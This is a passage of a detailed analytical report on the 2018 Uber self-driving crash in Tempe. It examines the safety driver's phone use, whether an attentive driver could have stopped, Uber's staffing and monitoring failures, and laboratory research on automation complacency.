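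The defence's account also conflicts with what Vasquez said in 2018. She said that both phones were somewhere other than the console, told police that she had used neither, and told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet. She may have been shaken, frightened or worried about her job when she made these statements, but they do not support the defence's account.

The Slack explanation rests on less evidence than the argument about the cases. The lawyers rely on her duty to follow the messages, not on a log of what headquarters sent that night. Slack's records might have shown whether enough messages arrived to explain a look every eight seconds. The duty is also hard to reconcile with Uber's other rules. None of the four duties in its operating procedures involved following messages, and the company banned phone use at the wheel. After taking over from the system, drivers were to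 pull over or finish the route before reporting the event to a supervisor. Uber could still have required drivers to follow Slack despite its written rules.

Her behaviour in the video fits either account. She might have glanced at a screen every few seconds to follow a singing contest she was mostly listening to, or to check a busy chat channel. The show or the messages could have made her laugh, even if she was only listening to the show. The 26.5-second look is long for reading one message, but she could have been catching up on several.

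On balance, the defence has raised serious doubt that the safety driver was watching *The Voice*, but it has not established that she was reading Slack. The police and the NTSB treated the phone streaming the show and the phone in the console as the same device, but there is better evidence that they were different phones.

Vasquez deserves much less blame if she was reading messages because her employer insisted on it than if she was watching television for her own amusement, since her employer's instructions would then have conflicted. The distinction matters much less to explaining the crash, because every account has her eyes off the road for about five of the last six seconds. In all but her own early account, she was looking at a phone.

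The gaze figures also do not measure her attention. The NTSB found that she was looking away from the console for 66 percent of the driving time, but a person can face the road without taking in much of it, particularly after many laps of the same loop with a show playing. The only direct evidence of her readiness to take over is her three-second response to the disengagement alert earlier in the drive, which does not show how well she could spot a hazard without an alert.

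## Whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash

Vasquez's inattention to the road explains the crash only if an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The evidence made public in the first few days suggested that no driver could have done so.

### The dashcam video

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or automated. She said Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). Moir was relying on video from the car's outside cameras, and her department's investigation had just begun, as Phoenix New Times later pointed out.

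Police released the video on 21 March. CBS News reported that the car's lights did not reach Herzberg until a second or two before impact, which raised doubts that the car could have stopped. But the forensic engineer Zachary Moore analysed the footage and concluded that a typical driver would have stopped about eight feet short of her, according to AJOT, a transport trade publication. In an interview quoted by the cycling-law site AZ Bike Law, Moir later conceded, "Perhaps I should have worded it differently".

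The video did not reliably show what a person in the car could have seen. Herzberg appears in it about two seconds before impact, first her white shoes and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. She was wearing a dark coat, and the bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. But the NTSB warned that the camera's lens and resolution probably made the recording differ from Vasquez's view. Its investigators visited the site at the same hour in the following days and found the visibility considerably better than in the video. Six street lights stood within about 600 feet of the crash site, the nearest two 47 and 57 feet before the point of impact.

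Prosecutors had doubts about the video too. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney then handling the case, asked for an expert analysis of what someone in the driver's seat would have seen. That July police closed part of the street for a lighting test, according to the Associated Press' *Police test lighting in probe of Uber self-driving crash* (2019). Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) reports that Wolf Technical Services, the Indiana firm that did the analysis, found two to three times as much light as a driver with normal vision needs to see colour and fine detail. The firm could not explain why Uber's video was so dark.

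Wolf also concluded that there was enough light for Vasquez to recognise a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even without headlights. But at that distance the Volvo was about half a minute from the crash site, and Herzberg was almost certainly not in the road yet, so Vasquez would not have had the chance to see her crossing then.

### When Herzberg came into view

The police sight test four days after the crash gave shorter distances. The officer driving the Volvo at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. According to *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critique of the police work by human factors writer Green, police also tried a position closer to the Volvo's lane, and the distance rose to more than 800 feet.

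Green objects that the stand-in was in the wrong place for a car 637 feet away. By his account, she stood about 22 feet to the left of the point of impact. Herzberg reached roughly that spot when the Volvo was 243 feet away, and she was probably still on the median when it was 637 feet away. The NTSB also noted that the test did not reproduce the positions of the car and the pedestrian in the crash. The officer had the further advantage of knowing what he was looking for. Still, the test shows there was enough light for an alert person to make out a figure in dark clothes at more than twice the distance that mattered.

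The NTSB used Herzberg's positions as logged by the automated driving system (ADS). The ADS first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 350 feet ahead of the car. Accounting for the height of the driver's seat, investigators found nothing that would have blocked the driver's view of her from that moment on.

Even with a clear view, an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The Volvo was still finishing a long left-hand curve and had not yet emerged from under a highway overpass. Drivers in a curve tend to keep their eyes on their own lane, according to studies the NTSB cites, and Herzberg was out to the left. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet from the crash site. Herzberg had just stepped into the lane beside the Volvo's, where a driver scanning a straight road would normally look. The NTSB gave results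 for both moments.

### Stopping distance and reaction time

Police braking tests found that the Volvo could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch, or about 29.6 feet per second squared. At 44 mph the car covers 64.5 feet per second. Its stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration:

64.5 ÷ 29.6 ≈ 2.2 seconds

The distance it covers while stopping is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

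64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

The longest a driver could have waited before braking hard is the distance available minus 70 feet, divided by the car's speed. The NTSB's figures are shorter.

| | When the ADS first detected Herzberg | When the car left the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Time before impact | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Distance to the crash site | 350 feet | 243 feet |
| Latest start of braking, NTSB | 3.5 seconds later | 1.9 seconds later |
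| Latest start of braking, from distances | 4.3 seconds later | 2.7 seconds later |

The NTSB does not explain its method, but it appears to have subtracted the full stopping time, which it put at 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. That gives exactly 3.5 seconds for the earlier moment and 1.8 for the later one. If it did, its estimate that an attentive driver would have had "2 to 4 seconds" to notice Herzberg and respond is cautious. The car would cover about 135 feet in 2.1 seconds at full speed but only about half that while braking, so the driver could have started braking later than this method assumes and still stopped in time.

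The distance-based figures assume hard braking. An ordinary driver who braked at only 0.7 g would need about 92 feet to stop, and so could wait 2.3 seconds after the curve before braking, instead of 2.7.

The police took their reaction times from a forensic textbook by Olson, Dewar and Farber. In a passage quoted by Green, Olson, Dewar and Farber put the time from noticing a pedestrian to starting to respond at probably 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. Green would add 0.25 to 0.3 seconds for the eyes to turn to someone at the side of the view. A slow but normal driver would then need about 1.5 seconds to start responding after noticing Herzberg. Leaving the curve, that driver would have had a little over a second to notice her, or less than half a second by the NTSB's stricter figure. A driver who looked left as soon as the view opened would have had well over two seconds.

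By the time Vasquez looked up, about one second before impact, no driver could have stopped the car before it hit Herzberg. It was about 60 feet from her and needed about 66 feet to stop, even with the brakes fully applied at once. A driver who began braking after 0.6 seconds would have hit her at about 33 mph instead of 39, and one who needed 1.25 seconds would not have braked before the impact. Vasquez responded in just under a second by the NTSB's timing, which is an ordinary reaction time.

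### The police estimate

Tempe police reached a firmer conclusion than the NTSB by a different route. As Green describes it, they started with the 637 feet from the sight test and reduced it three times:

1. They multiplied by 0.67, to get from one test driver to the average of a larger group, which gave 427 feet.
2. They halved the result, because a real driver would not be expecting a pedestrian.
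3. They took off another third, to reach a distance at which 85 percent of drivers could see and identify her.

The result was 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds at 44 mph. Police calculated that from that distance, an attentive driver with a half-second reaction time would have stopped 42.6 feet short of Herzberg.

*Tempe Police*, in Equipment World, reported that police put Vasquez's own reaction time at half a second. Green points out that they measured it from the video frame in which she looked up to the frame blurred by the impact. That interval is the time she had before the collision, not the time she took to respond. Half a second is also shorter than the textbook range for reaction times, so the 42.6-foot margin deserves little weight.

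Their calculation for a slower driver, with a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, is more informative. By the arithmetic above, the car would still have skidded about eight feet past the point of impact, but it would have got there later, and Herzberg was walking out of its path. According to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, police calculated that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed 2.1 feet to get clear.

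That is a margin of about six inches. Marsland, the police detective, called the crash "entirely avoidable", which is too confident for a result that close. The calculation also depends on her walking speed. Police assumed 4.67 feet per second, while Green estimates 6.32, and at his speed she would have covered 3.6 feet in the extra time. If the car had still hit her, it would have been going roughly 15 mph, and a person is much more likely to survive being hit at that speed than at 39 mph.

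Volvo's simulated car avoided the pedestrian mostly by slowing down enough for her to walk clear. A driver relying on that would still have had to brake fully from about 60 feet away, compared with 70 feet for a complete stop, so the driver would have gained only about a seventh of a second to react. Neither the police nor the NTSB calculated whether a driver could have steered left and passed behind her.

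Green thinks the police should have started from the NTSB's 350 feet instead of 637. The same three reductions then leave 79 feet, or about 1.2 seconds, too little for almost any driver to stop. His correction is also flawed. The 637 feet came from a test of how far away an officer could make out a person in that light. The 350 feet is how far the car was from Herzberg when its sensors detected her, and the NTSB did not present it as the limit of what a driver could see. The reductions for poor visibility and surprise are meant for a measured viewing distance, so they should not be applied to the 350 feet.

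His doubts about the reductions themselves are better founded. He traces the halving to a 1938 experiment by Roper and Howard, in which drivers met a dummy standing straight ahead in their lane, whereas Herzberg came from the side. In the same experiment, the 85th-percentile driver saw the unexpected dummy from 40 percent of the distance at which drivers saw an expected one, so a consistent calculation would have cut the distance further. Police had taken the method from a footnote that does not explain where the numbers came from.

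### Seeing and noticing

Green argues more broadly that a person can be visible without being conspicuous. Police measured about 7 to 10 lux near the road surface. Some researchers recommend 10 lux at face height even at a marked crosswalk, where drivers have a reason to expect people, and others recommend 20 or 40. Headlights also point slightly to the right, and Herzberg came from the left. Wolf found that Vasquez could easily have seen her, but a driver who was not expecting anyone might still not have noticed her.

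The geometry of the approach also made her easy to miss. When a car and a walker are on course to collide and neither changes speed much, the walker stays at nearly the same angle from the driver's line of sight, so there is little of the sideways movement that helps catch the eye. Green calculates that she would have become large, bright and directly ahead only in the last 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. He concludes that many normal drivers, possibly most, could not have avoided her.

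This shows that a normal driver could have missed Herzberg, but not that most would have. Based on the positions in the NTSB's report, she was only about 5 degrees left of straight ahead for the last several seconds, roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length. A driver checking an open road would often look that far to the side, and one glance at her would have been enough. On Visual Expert, the site that carries his critique, Green also states a more modest conclusion, that "some normal drivers" would not have avoided the collision. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The evidence supports "likely" better than "entirely avoidable" or the police chief's first impression.

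### Waiting for the car to act

All of these estimates assume a driver who brakes on seeing a hazard. A safety driver might instead wait to see whether the car responds. Green criticises the police for relying on studies of people driving conventional cars, because someone supervising automation would normally expect the system to alert them if it could not handle a situation.

A safety driver in Uber's cars could reasonably have waited a while for the car to brake, since the company wanted safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. But this left her little time to react. Within its own limits, the ADS needed about 140 feet to stop from that speed. If she had waited until that distance for it to start braking, she would have had another 70 feet, or 1.1 seconds, before she had to brake at full force herself. That is enough time for a quick reaction but not for the slowest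 normal one, and she would have had to know exactly when the car should have begun to slow.

The required posture, with hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, would have saved some of that time. Vasquez told police that her hands were off the wheel and her feet off the pedals. Earlier in the drive she had needed three seconds to take the wheel after a disengagement alert. That would have been too long for a driver who first noticed Herzberg as the car left the curve, though people respond more slowly to a routine alert than to a person in the road.

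An attentive person driving an ordinary car would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. This is less certain for an attentive safety driver who trusted the system, because in some experiments people supervising automation crashed even though they were watching the road.

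## How Uber staffed and supervised the job

Vasquez was alone in the car when it hit Herzberg. When she joined Uber ATG in June 2017, the company required two people in every car that was driving itself. It dropped that rule in September and October 2017, and she began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

### From two people to one

Under the old arrangement, the safety driver watched the road while the second operator, in the front passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. According to the NTSB staff paper on Uber's operations, the second operator also pointed out abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and kept in touch with the operations base.

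Uber ATG told the NTSB that a new dashboard tablet had made logging events simple enough for one person to do while monitoring the car. Using one driver per car instead of two also let Uber put more cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, which draws on interviews with current and former staff, reported that this doubled the miles Uber could log with the same number of drivers.

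An Uber spokeswoman gave a different explanation to CityLab (2018), a news site about cities. She said the company had found it could add the notes from the car's logs once the car was back at base. That may have been true of some notes, but under Uber's procedures the lone driver still had to tag events on the tablet as soon as it was safe.

She also said that the second operator had never been responsible for the car's safety. She was formally right, since only the safety driver had the duty to take over. But a colleague who calls out road signs and points out bad driving is still watching the road.

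When Uber removed the second operator, each car had one fewer person watching the road. Ryan Kelley, a former Uber safety driver in Pittsburgh, told CityLab that second operators used to watch the sidewalks for people about to dart into traffic. The NTSB counted the second operator as a layer of safety redundancy for this reason, though it is uncertain how often one would catch what the driver missed.

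The change also removed a check on the driver's conduct. It is harder to look at a phone for half a minute with a colleague in the next seat. Uber ATG encouraged its staff to report each other's violations, but once they worked alone they had little chance to see any. Kelley missed having a colleague in the car, because talking to someone had helped him stay alert.

The driver also took on the logging. A software engineer told Business Insider that this was like having drivers watch a phone "10 to 15% of the time". That is one person's impression. The NTSB thought drivers probably looked away infrequently, but agreed that the lone driver had more to do than before.

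The extra logging does not explain the crash, because Vasquez had not touched the logging tablet for 19 minutes when Herzberg crossed. The lack of a second person in the car matters more. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, or noticed Vasquez looking down and told her to stop.

### Objections to solo driving

Citing the New York Times, Morris (2018) wrote in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber moved to a single driver despite some employees' safety concerns. Ubergizmo (2018), summarising the same report, said they worried that a driver on their own would struggle to stay alert after hours of monotonous driving. Uber postponed the change to give drivers more training, but some drivers were still distracted or fell asleep at the wheel.

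Business Insider reported that a safety driver had also emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, with concerns about the decision. A former engineer told the outlet that drivers felt their feedback changed nothing.

These accounts rely on unnamed employees and leaked documents, but they are still fairly good evidence that staff raised the problem before the crash, since the Times and Business Insider each had sources inside the company.

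The two former safety drivers who spoke to CityLab after the crash give weaker evidence of what people thought before it. Uber had dismissed both of them earlier that year, and Kelley, who disputed the reason, was bitter about it. The other had worked on the loop where the crash happened and was proud of his time at Uber. He put much of the blame on Vasquez, who he said had failed at "her one job", but he also thought Uber had removed the second operator too soon.

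Uber's decision to postpone the change suggests that managers knew about the concern. Extra training could only partly address it, because a driver who knows the rules can still lose concentration. The NTSB concluded that Uber ATG had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective measures against it.

### Long shifts on the same roads

The Tempe safety drivers worked in ten teams. Vasquez had asked to join hers, which worked four 10.5-hour shifts a week, each with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. Uber ATG limited driving to 10 hours and required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after 4.5 hours at the wheel. It also recommended a 20-minute break every 2.5 hours.

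Both former drivers who spoke to CityLab found the repeated loops exhausting. Kelley said some managers pressed him to skip breaks and drive farther, and that his attention faded hours into a night shift. Uber replied that drivers could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to, without consequences.

Uber ATG had no fatigue management programme, which the NTSB considers basic for a transport company. Its only communication on the subject was a memo of 7 February 2018, which reminded supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined. After the crash, the company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

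Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so the length of the shift is unlikely to explain her inattention that night. Boredom is more plausible, because it can build up over months on the same route as well as over a single evening.

### Cameras that supervisors rarely used

Sixteen supervisors oversaw the 254 safety drivers in Tempe, about one for every 16. They couldn't see into the cars during a shift, but each car had a camera filming the driver. Vasquez had signed a form agreeing to be filmed.

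Uber told CityLab that it monitored drivers through spot-checks of this video and reports from the drivers and their colleagues. The NTSB found that the spot-checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Supervisors said they rarely looked at the video.

The video checks depended largely on colleagues, but Uber ATG had just stopped assigning a second operator to each car. The NTSB concluded that this change had made the weak oversight worse.

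Regular checks would have taken little work. Watching five minutes of video of each Tempe driver would have taken about 21 hours a week, or 80 minutes per supervisor. On the night of the crash, Vasquez spent about a third of the driving time looking down, so a five-minute sample of that drive would very probably have shown a problem. Video from her earlier shifts might also have shown one, depending on how she usually behaved, but nobody at Uber appears to have checked. In an interview with investigators, her supervisor did not mention reviewing any video of her.

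From 25 October nobody sat beside her either, so her clean record is even weaker evidence that she was attentive. Her bonus is weaker evidence too, because she worked alone for about three-quarters of the period it covered, and its criteria did not measure attentiveness anyway.

### How Uber enforced its phone ban

Uber ATG banned phone use in two rules with different penalties. The phone policy prohibited texting and dialling, even when the car was stopped in traffic, and offenders could face discipline "up to and including termination". A separate scale of infractions made dismissal the penalty for any physical use of a phone.

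Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked cabin video found that 18 safety drivers had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Its scale of infractions required dismissal for physically using a phone, and the NTSB does not explain why nine drivers kept their jobs.

Uber told CityLab that it had fired roughly a dozen drivers for using phones. The NTSB's figure is nine, and Uber's may be higher because it covers a longer period.

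At least 18 drivers used phones, and probably more. Managers mostly checked video after someone reported a driver, so they would have missed drivers nobody reported. Drivers working alone were the least likely to be reported.

The 18 also cannot be turned into a rate. Dividing it by the 254 drivers in Tempe gives 7 percent, but the NTSB does not say that all 18 worked there. Dividing it by the roughly 400 safety drivers CityLab counted across all of Uber's test sites gives 4.5 percent, but that count covers only people employed at one time and leaves out those who had already left. Both calculations also treat every unchecked driver as innocent.

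The share of checks that found a violation would overstate how common violations were, since managers mostly checked people they already suspected. It also cannot be calculated, because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation. The NTSB does not break the 18 cases down by month, so they cannot show whether phone use increased once drivers worked alone.

The phone ban had an exception for mounted, hands-free devices used for official duties such as navigation. The defence claims Vasquez was reading work messages, but reading Slack is closer to texting than to navigation, so the exception helps her only a little. But Uber's internal review after the crash recommended reinforcing clear guidelines on personal devices for "personal and work-related scenarios", which suggests that the rules on using phones for work needed attention.

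Vasquez signed a general form saying that she had read and would follow Uber's driver policies. The phone ban was in the booklet, but she did not sign the phone policy or the scale of infractions separately. The NTSB criticised this because companies usually have employees sign such rules one by one. The failing was minor in her case, since her training and the posters at the site had covered the ban.

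### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the testing group, sent an 890-word email warning Uber's executives about the test programme. According to Gizmodo, the recipients included Meyhofer, software vice-president Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. The technology news site The Information published the email that December. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that The Information had verified Miller's claims with current and former Uber employees.

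Miller claimed that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reported that he also wrote that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk. He thought some safety drivers behaved badly and lacked proper training or vetting. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a second person back in every car.

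Many outlets covered the email, but they all relied on The Information's copy, so the wide coverage adds little evidence that the email is reliable. The main support for it is that The Information checked it with other employees. Miller was about to leave for another job, which might have made him more candid or more critical.

The email was sent only five days before the crash, so the executives had little time to act on it. It is therefore weak evidence that they ignored a long-standing warning, but better evidence that someone who helped run the tests could see that solo driving was a problem before anyone died.

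### Nobody in charge of safety

Uber ATG had no operational safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It had a technical team for system safety, and Uber's ride-hailing business had its own safety team. ATG's head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties, despite having no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were safe.

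The division also had no formal safety plan setting out who should assess which risks. Uber relied on a list of company values, including "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets." These values didn't specify practical matters such as how often a supervisor should check a driver's video.

Drug testing is the clearest case of a rule that Uber did not enforce. Its policy required tests before hiring, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. In practice, testing varied from site to site, and the only employees Uber had tested before hiring started in or before May 2017. Uber hired Vasquez the following month, and she never took a test. Her supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash and could have asked her to take one, but no manager did. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Uber had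 never tested anyone for drugs, but the NTSB found that it had done so sporadically.

The NTSB grouped these failings under safety culture, meaning the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages risk. It concluded that Uber ATG's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, and specifically to Vasquez's long distraction.

The missing drug tests and signatures show that Uber was careless about its own rules, but they probably had little to do with why the driver looked down. The rarity of video checks is much more relevant, because the threat of being caught is one of the few things that could have stopped a driver who knew the rule and was alone. A safety manager might well have noticed that the checks were too rare. The outside consultants Uber hired after the crash did, and they recommended regular, unannounced checks on drivers.

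The company later set up a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It made employees sign the phone and disciplinary policies individually and let any of them request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It also began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to finish by 2024. When employees asked about the division's culture at a staff meeting, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said "we have screwed up," according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

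### How reliable the car seemed

A safety driver with no supervisor watching and no colleague in the car had to judge alone how much attention the car needed. They would have based that judgment mostly on how often they had seen the car make mistakes.

The system rarely made serious mistakes. Uber's cars had driven the Mill Avenue loop about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents. Two were vandalism by a passing pedestrian, and the system itself drove into something only once, when it hit the bollard, so most drivers would never have seen that happen.

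Miller's figures suggest that damage was more common. He wrote that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles. CityLab, citing the New York Times, reported that they had driven two million miles by December 2017, so his rate would mean more than 130 collisions. If a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, as he wrote, that would be about a dozen in one month, a third of the 37 Uber recorded in 18 months. He may have been counting scrapes that happened while people were driving the cars, which Uber's figure leaves out.

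Minor mistakes were much more frequent. Wakabayashi (2018), in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, reported in the New York Times that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions, when the human takes over. The cars had trouble with construction zones and tall vehicles such as big trucks. The article drew on about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Arizona tests.

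| Cars and period | Miles between interventions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, one Tempe loop, one week in March 2017 | 0.67 | CityLab |
| Uber, Arizona, March 2018 | Struggling to reach 13 | Wakabayshi |
| Uber, according to Miller, March 2018 | 1 to 3 | Smart Cities Dive |
| Waymo, California, 2017 | Nearly 5,600 | Wakabayshi |

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, drove far more miles per intervention. But the two companies tested on different roads, and a cautious driver who takes over early lowers the figure even for a good system. Uber told CityLab that miles per intervention did not measure the overall safety of its testing. The figures are more useful as a guide to how busy the safety driver was.

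On the night of the crash, Vasquez's car took about 24 minutes to complete a lap. At that pace, a driver who took over every 0.67 miles would have done so about every minute and a half, and one who took over every 13 miles would have done so about every 27 minutes. If both figures are typical, the job changed within a year from frequent correction to mostly watching, and Vasquez joined partway through.

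Her last drive fits the later figure better than Miller's. In 39 minutes on public roads, the automation stopped once, when the system handed back control 19 minutes before the crash. The former Tempe driver who spoke to CityLab said an hour or two could pass without a takeover. Some routes and software versions presumably required fewer takeovers than others.

Vasquez had reason to distrust the car, and Uber paid her to watch for its mistakes. If the car needed help about every 13 miles, she would have taken over between 200 and 350 times in her 152 hours of autonomous driving. Those takeovers would have reminded her often that the system was unfinished.

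Most of those mistakes were probably harmless, though, and some made the car look overcautious. The former Tempe driver said cars sometimes braked for steam rising from a pothole. Someone used to a car that stops for steam might well assume it would stop for a person. He said drivers were tempted to look away because "if anything happens, the car is going to react."

Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who tests automated vehicles, told CityLab that some older driver-assistance systems were safer in one respect because they were less capable. An early form of adaptive cruise control could not detect stationary vehicles, so drivers knew they had to watch for stopped traffic. The weakness in Uber's system that killed Herzberg was much harder for drivers to notice, because Vasquez and her colleagues often met people crossing between intersections and the cars had not hit any of them until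 that night.

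## Laboratory evidence on watching automation that usually works

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing experiments, reviews and accident investigations going back to 1982. Most of that research concerns pilots, air traffic controllers and people at computer consoles, and it applies only partly to a safety driver with a phone.

The board gave two definitions of complacency. The first, from a 2002 NASA report, describes a state of mind, "self-satisfaction that can result in non-vigilance" in someone who wrongly assumes that all is well. The second, based on the research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), describes only poor monitoring. By the second definition, Vasquez was complacent if the car's reliability led her to stop watching, whatever she was thinking, while the first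 requires evidence that she believed the car would drive safely.

### How attention fades on watch

Psychologists were studying this kind of work in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed more jumps after half an hour than at the start. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it happens even to people who are awake and looking at the dial.

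Drivers in simulators show the same decline. During one 40-minute drive in a simulated, partially automated car, people became worse at spotting hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They also did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching a machine is not restful. One explanation is that sustained watching uses up a limited supply of attention.

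Vasquez's last drive was about as long as the simulated one, but her behaviour doesn't follow this pattern. She was already looking towards the console before the car reached a public road. Her longest look away came about 15 minutes into the drive, and in the last three minutes she looked down at almost the same rate as over the whole trip. A decline that builds up during a session can't explain behaviour present from the start. Such a decline may have dulled her attention during the two-thirds of the drive when she wasn't looking at the console, but no record measures that.

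### The 1993 experiments

Mackworth's watchers had no automation to help them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants automation that was usually or sometimes right. The NTSB lists this work as industrial monitoring, but the study used a flight simulation on a personal computer.

Forty people took part in two experiments, in four 30-minute sessions. By hand, they kept a moving marker on target, a task called tracking, and managed an aircraft's fuel. An automated routine did a third task, checking the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

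Parasuraman and colleagues defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the others. The researchers described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

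The experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, and the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. Vasquez's work had features of both conditions. Uber changed its software often enough to brief drivers on the latest version every shift, so the car's reliability must have varied from week to week. But on the night of the crash the system had been driving for 19 minutes without handing back control, about as long as it took complacency to appear in the experiment.

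In the same research, participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The NTSB's statement that humans are "very poor at this task" is therefore too sweeping. The board acknowledged that complacency is lower in simple tasks, but it never discussed whether Vasquez's task was simple.

Vasquez was assigned to watch the road, keep her hands and feet ready and tag the occasional event, which is close to the condition in which participants did well. But there are good reasons not to expect the same performance from her. Researchers can measure a detection rate only if several malfunctions occur in each session, while a safety driver might work for weeks before the car does something dangerous. The participants also watched for two hours in total, while Vasquez had spent 152 hours in a car that was driving itself.

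Other experiments have had mixed results. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people monitored traffic with or without a computer aid that pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft. The researchers expected those with the aid to be less alert and to miss more conflicts when it failed, but the results did not support this. A 2001 study of controllers, cited by the NTSB, did find complacency. Complacency is real, but it doesn't appear every time someone oversees a machine, and in the 1993 experiments it depended on having other work to do.

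Vasquez's lawyers say she was reading work messages on Slack because Uber required it. If they are right, her employer had given her a second task that drew her eyes from the road, which makes her situation closer to the laboratory experiments than if she was watching *The Voice* by choice.

### Practice, expertise and instructions

Vasquez could have become complacent even though she had completed an Uber training course of at least three weeks and knew the Mill Avenue loop well. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

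Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent a related error called automation bias, which is undue reliance on a machine that advises a person what to do. The person may fail to act because the machine gave no prompt, or may act on a wrong prompt. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both, so the finding is at least relevant to a safety driver. A driver who sees a pedestrian and does nothing because the car has not reacted is making the first kind of error.

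This weakens the case for Uber's response in 2017, when it postponed solo driving to give its drivers more training. However, "simple practice" may mean many hours with a system that works, which was most of what Vasquez had after her first month. Practice built around failures might work better, and Uber's track course did include some staged hazards.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

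Even a safety driver who is looking at the road may wait too long for the car to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this problem with 106 drivers. All six researchers worked for Volvo Cars. The main result concerns 76 of the drivers, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analyzed video of what each of them did.

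The drivers sat at the wheel of a 2016 Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was there to control it, an arrangement researchers call "Wizard of Oz". For 30 minutes it followed another car at a constant distance, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph).

The participants knew they had to supervise the system. Sixteen received written instructions and 60 received classroom training. Both explained that the system had limits and that participants might have to step in, for example if there was an object in the lane. If they looked away repeatedly or for too long, the dashboard displayed a reminder. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

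At the end of the half hour, either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car was in the lane. The driver could first see the object from 206 metres, or 11 seconds, away. The car in front then hid it until that car suddenly changed lanes, about 3 seconds before the test car would reach the object. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object.

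| Hands on wheel | Object | Drivers | Hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Dummy car | 15 | 5 |
| Required | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Not required | Dummy car | 15 | 3 |
| Not required | Garbage bag | 31 | 9 |

The drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't, 30 percent compared with 26 percent. Drivers hit the dummy car as often as the garbage bag, so a belief that a bag isn't worth avoiding doesn't explain the result.

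All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 who crashed braked. About a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never began to steer.

Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association, because they asked about trust after the event, and a driver who had just hit something might answer differently. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so trust alone did not determine the outcome.

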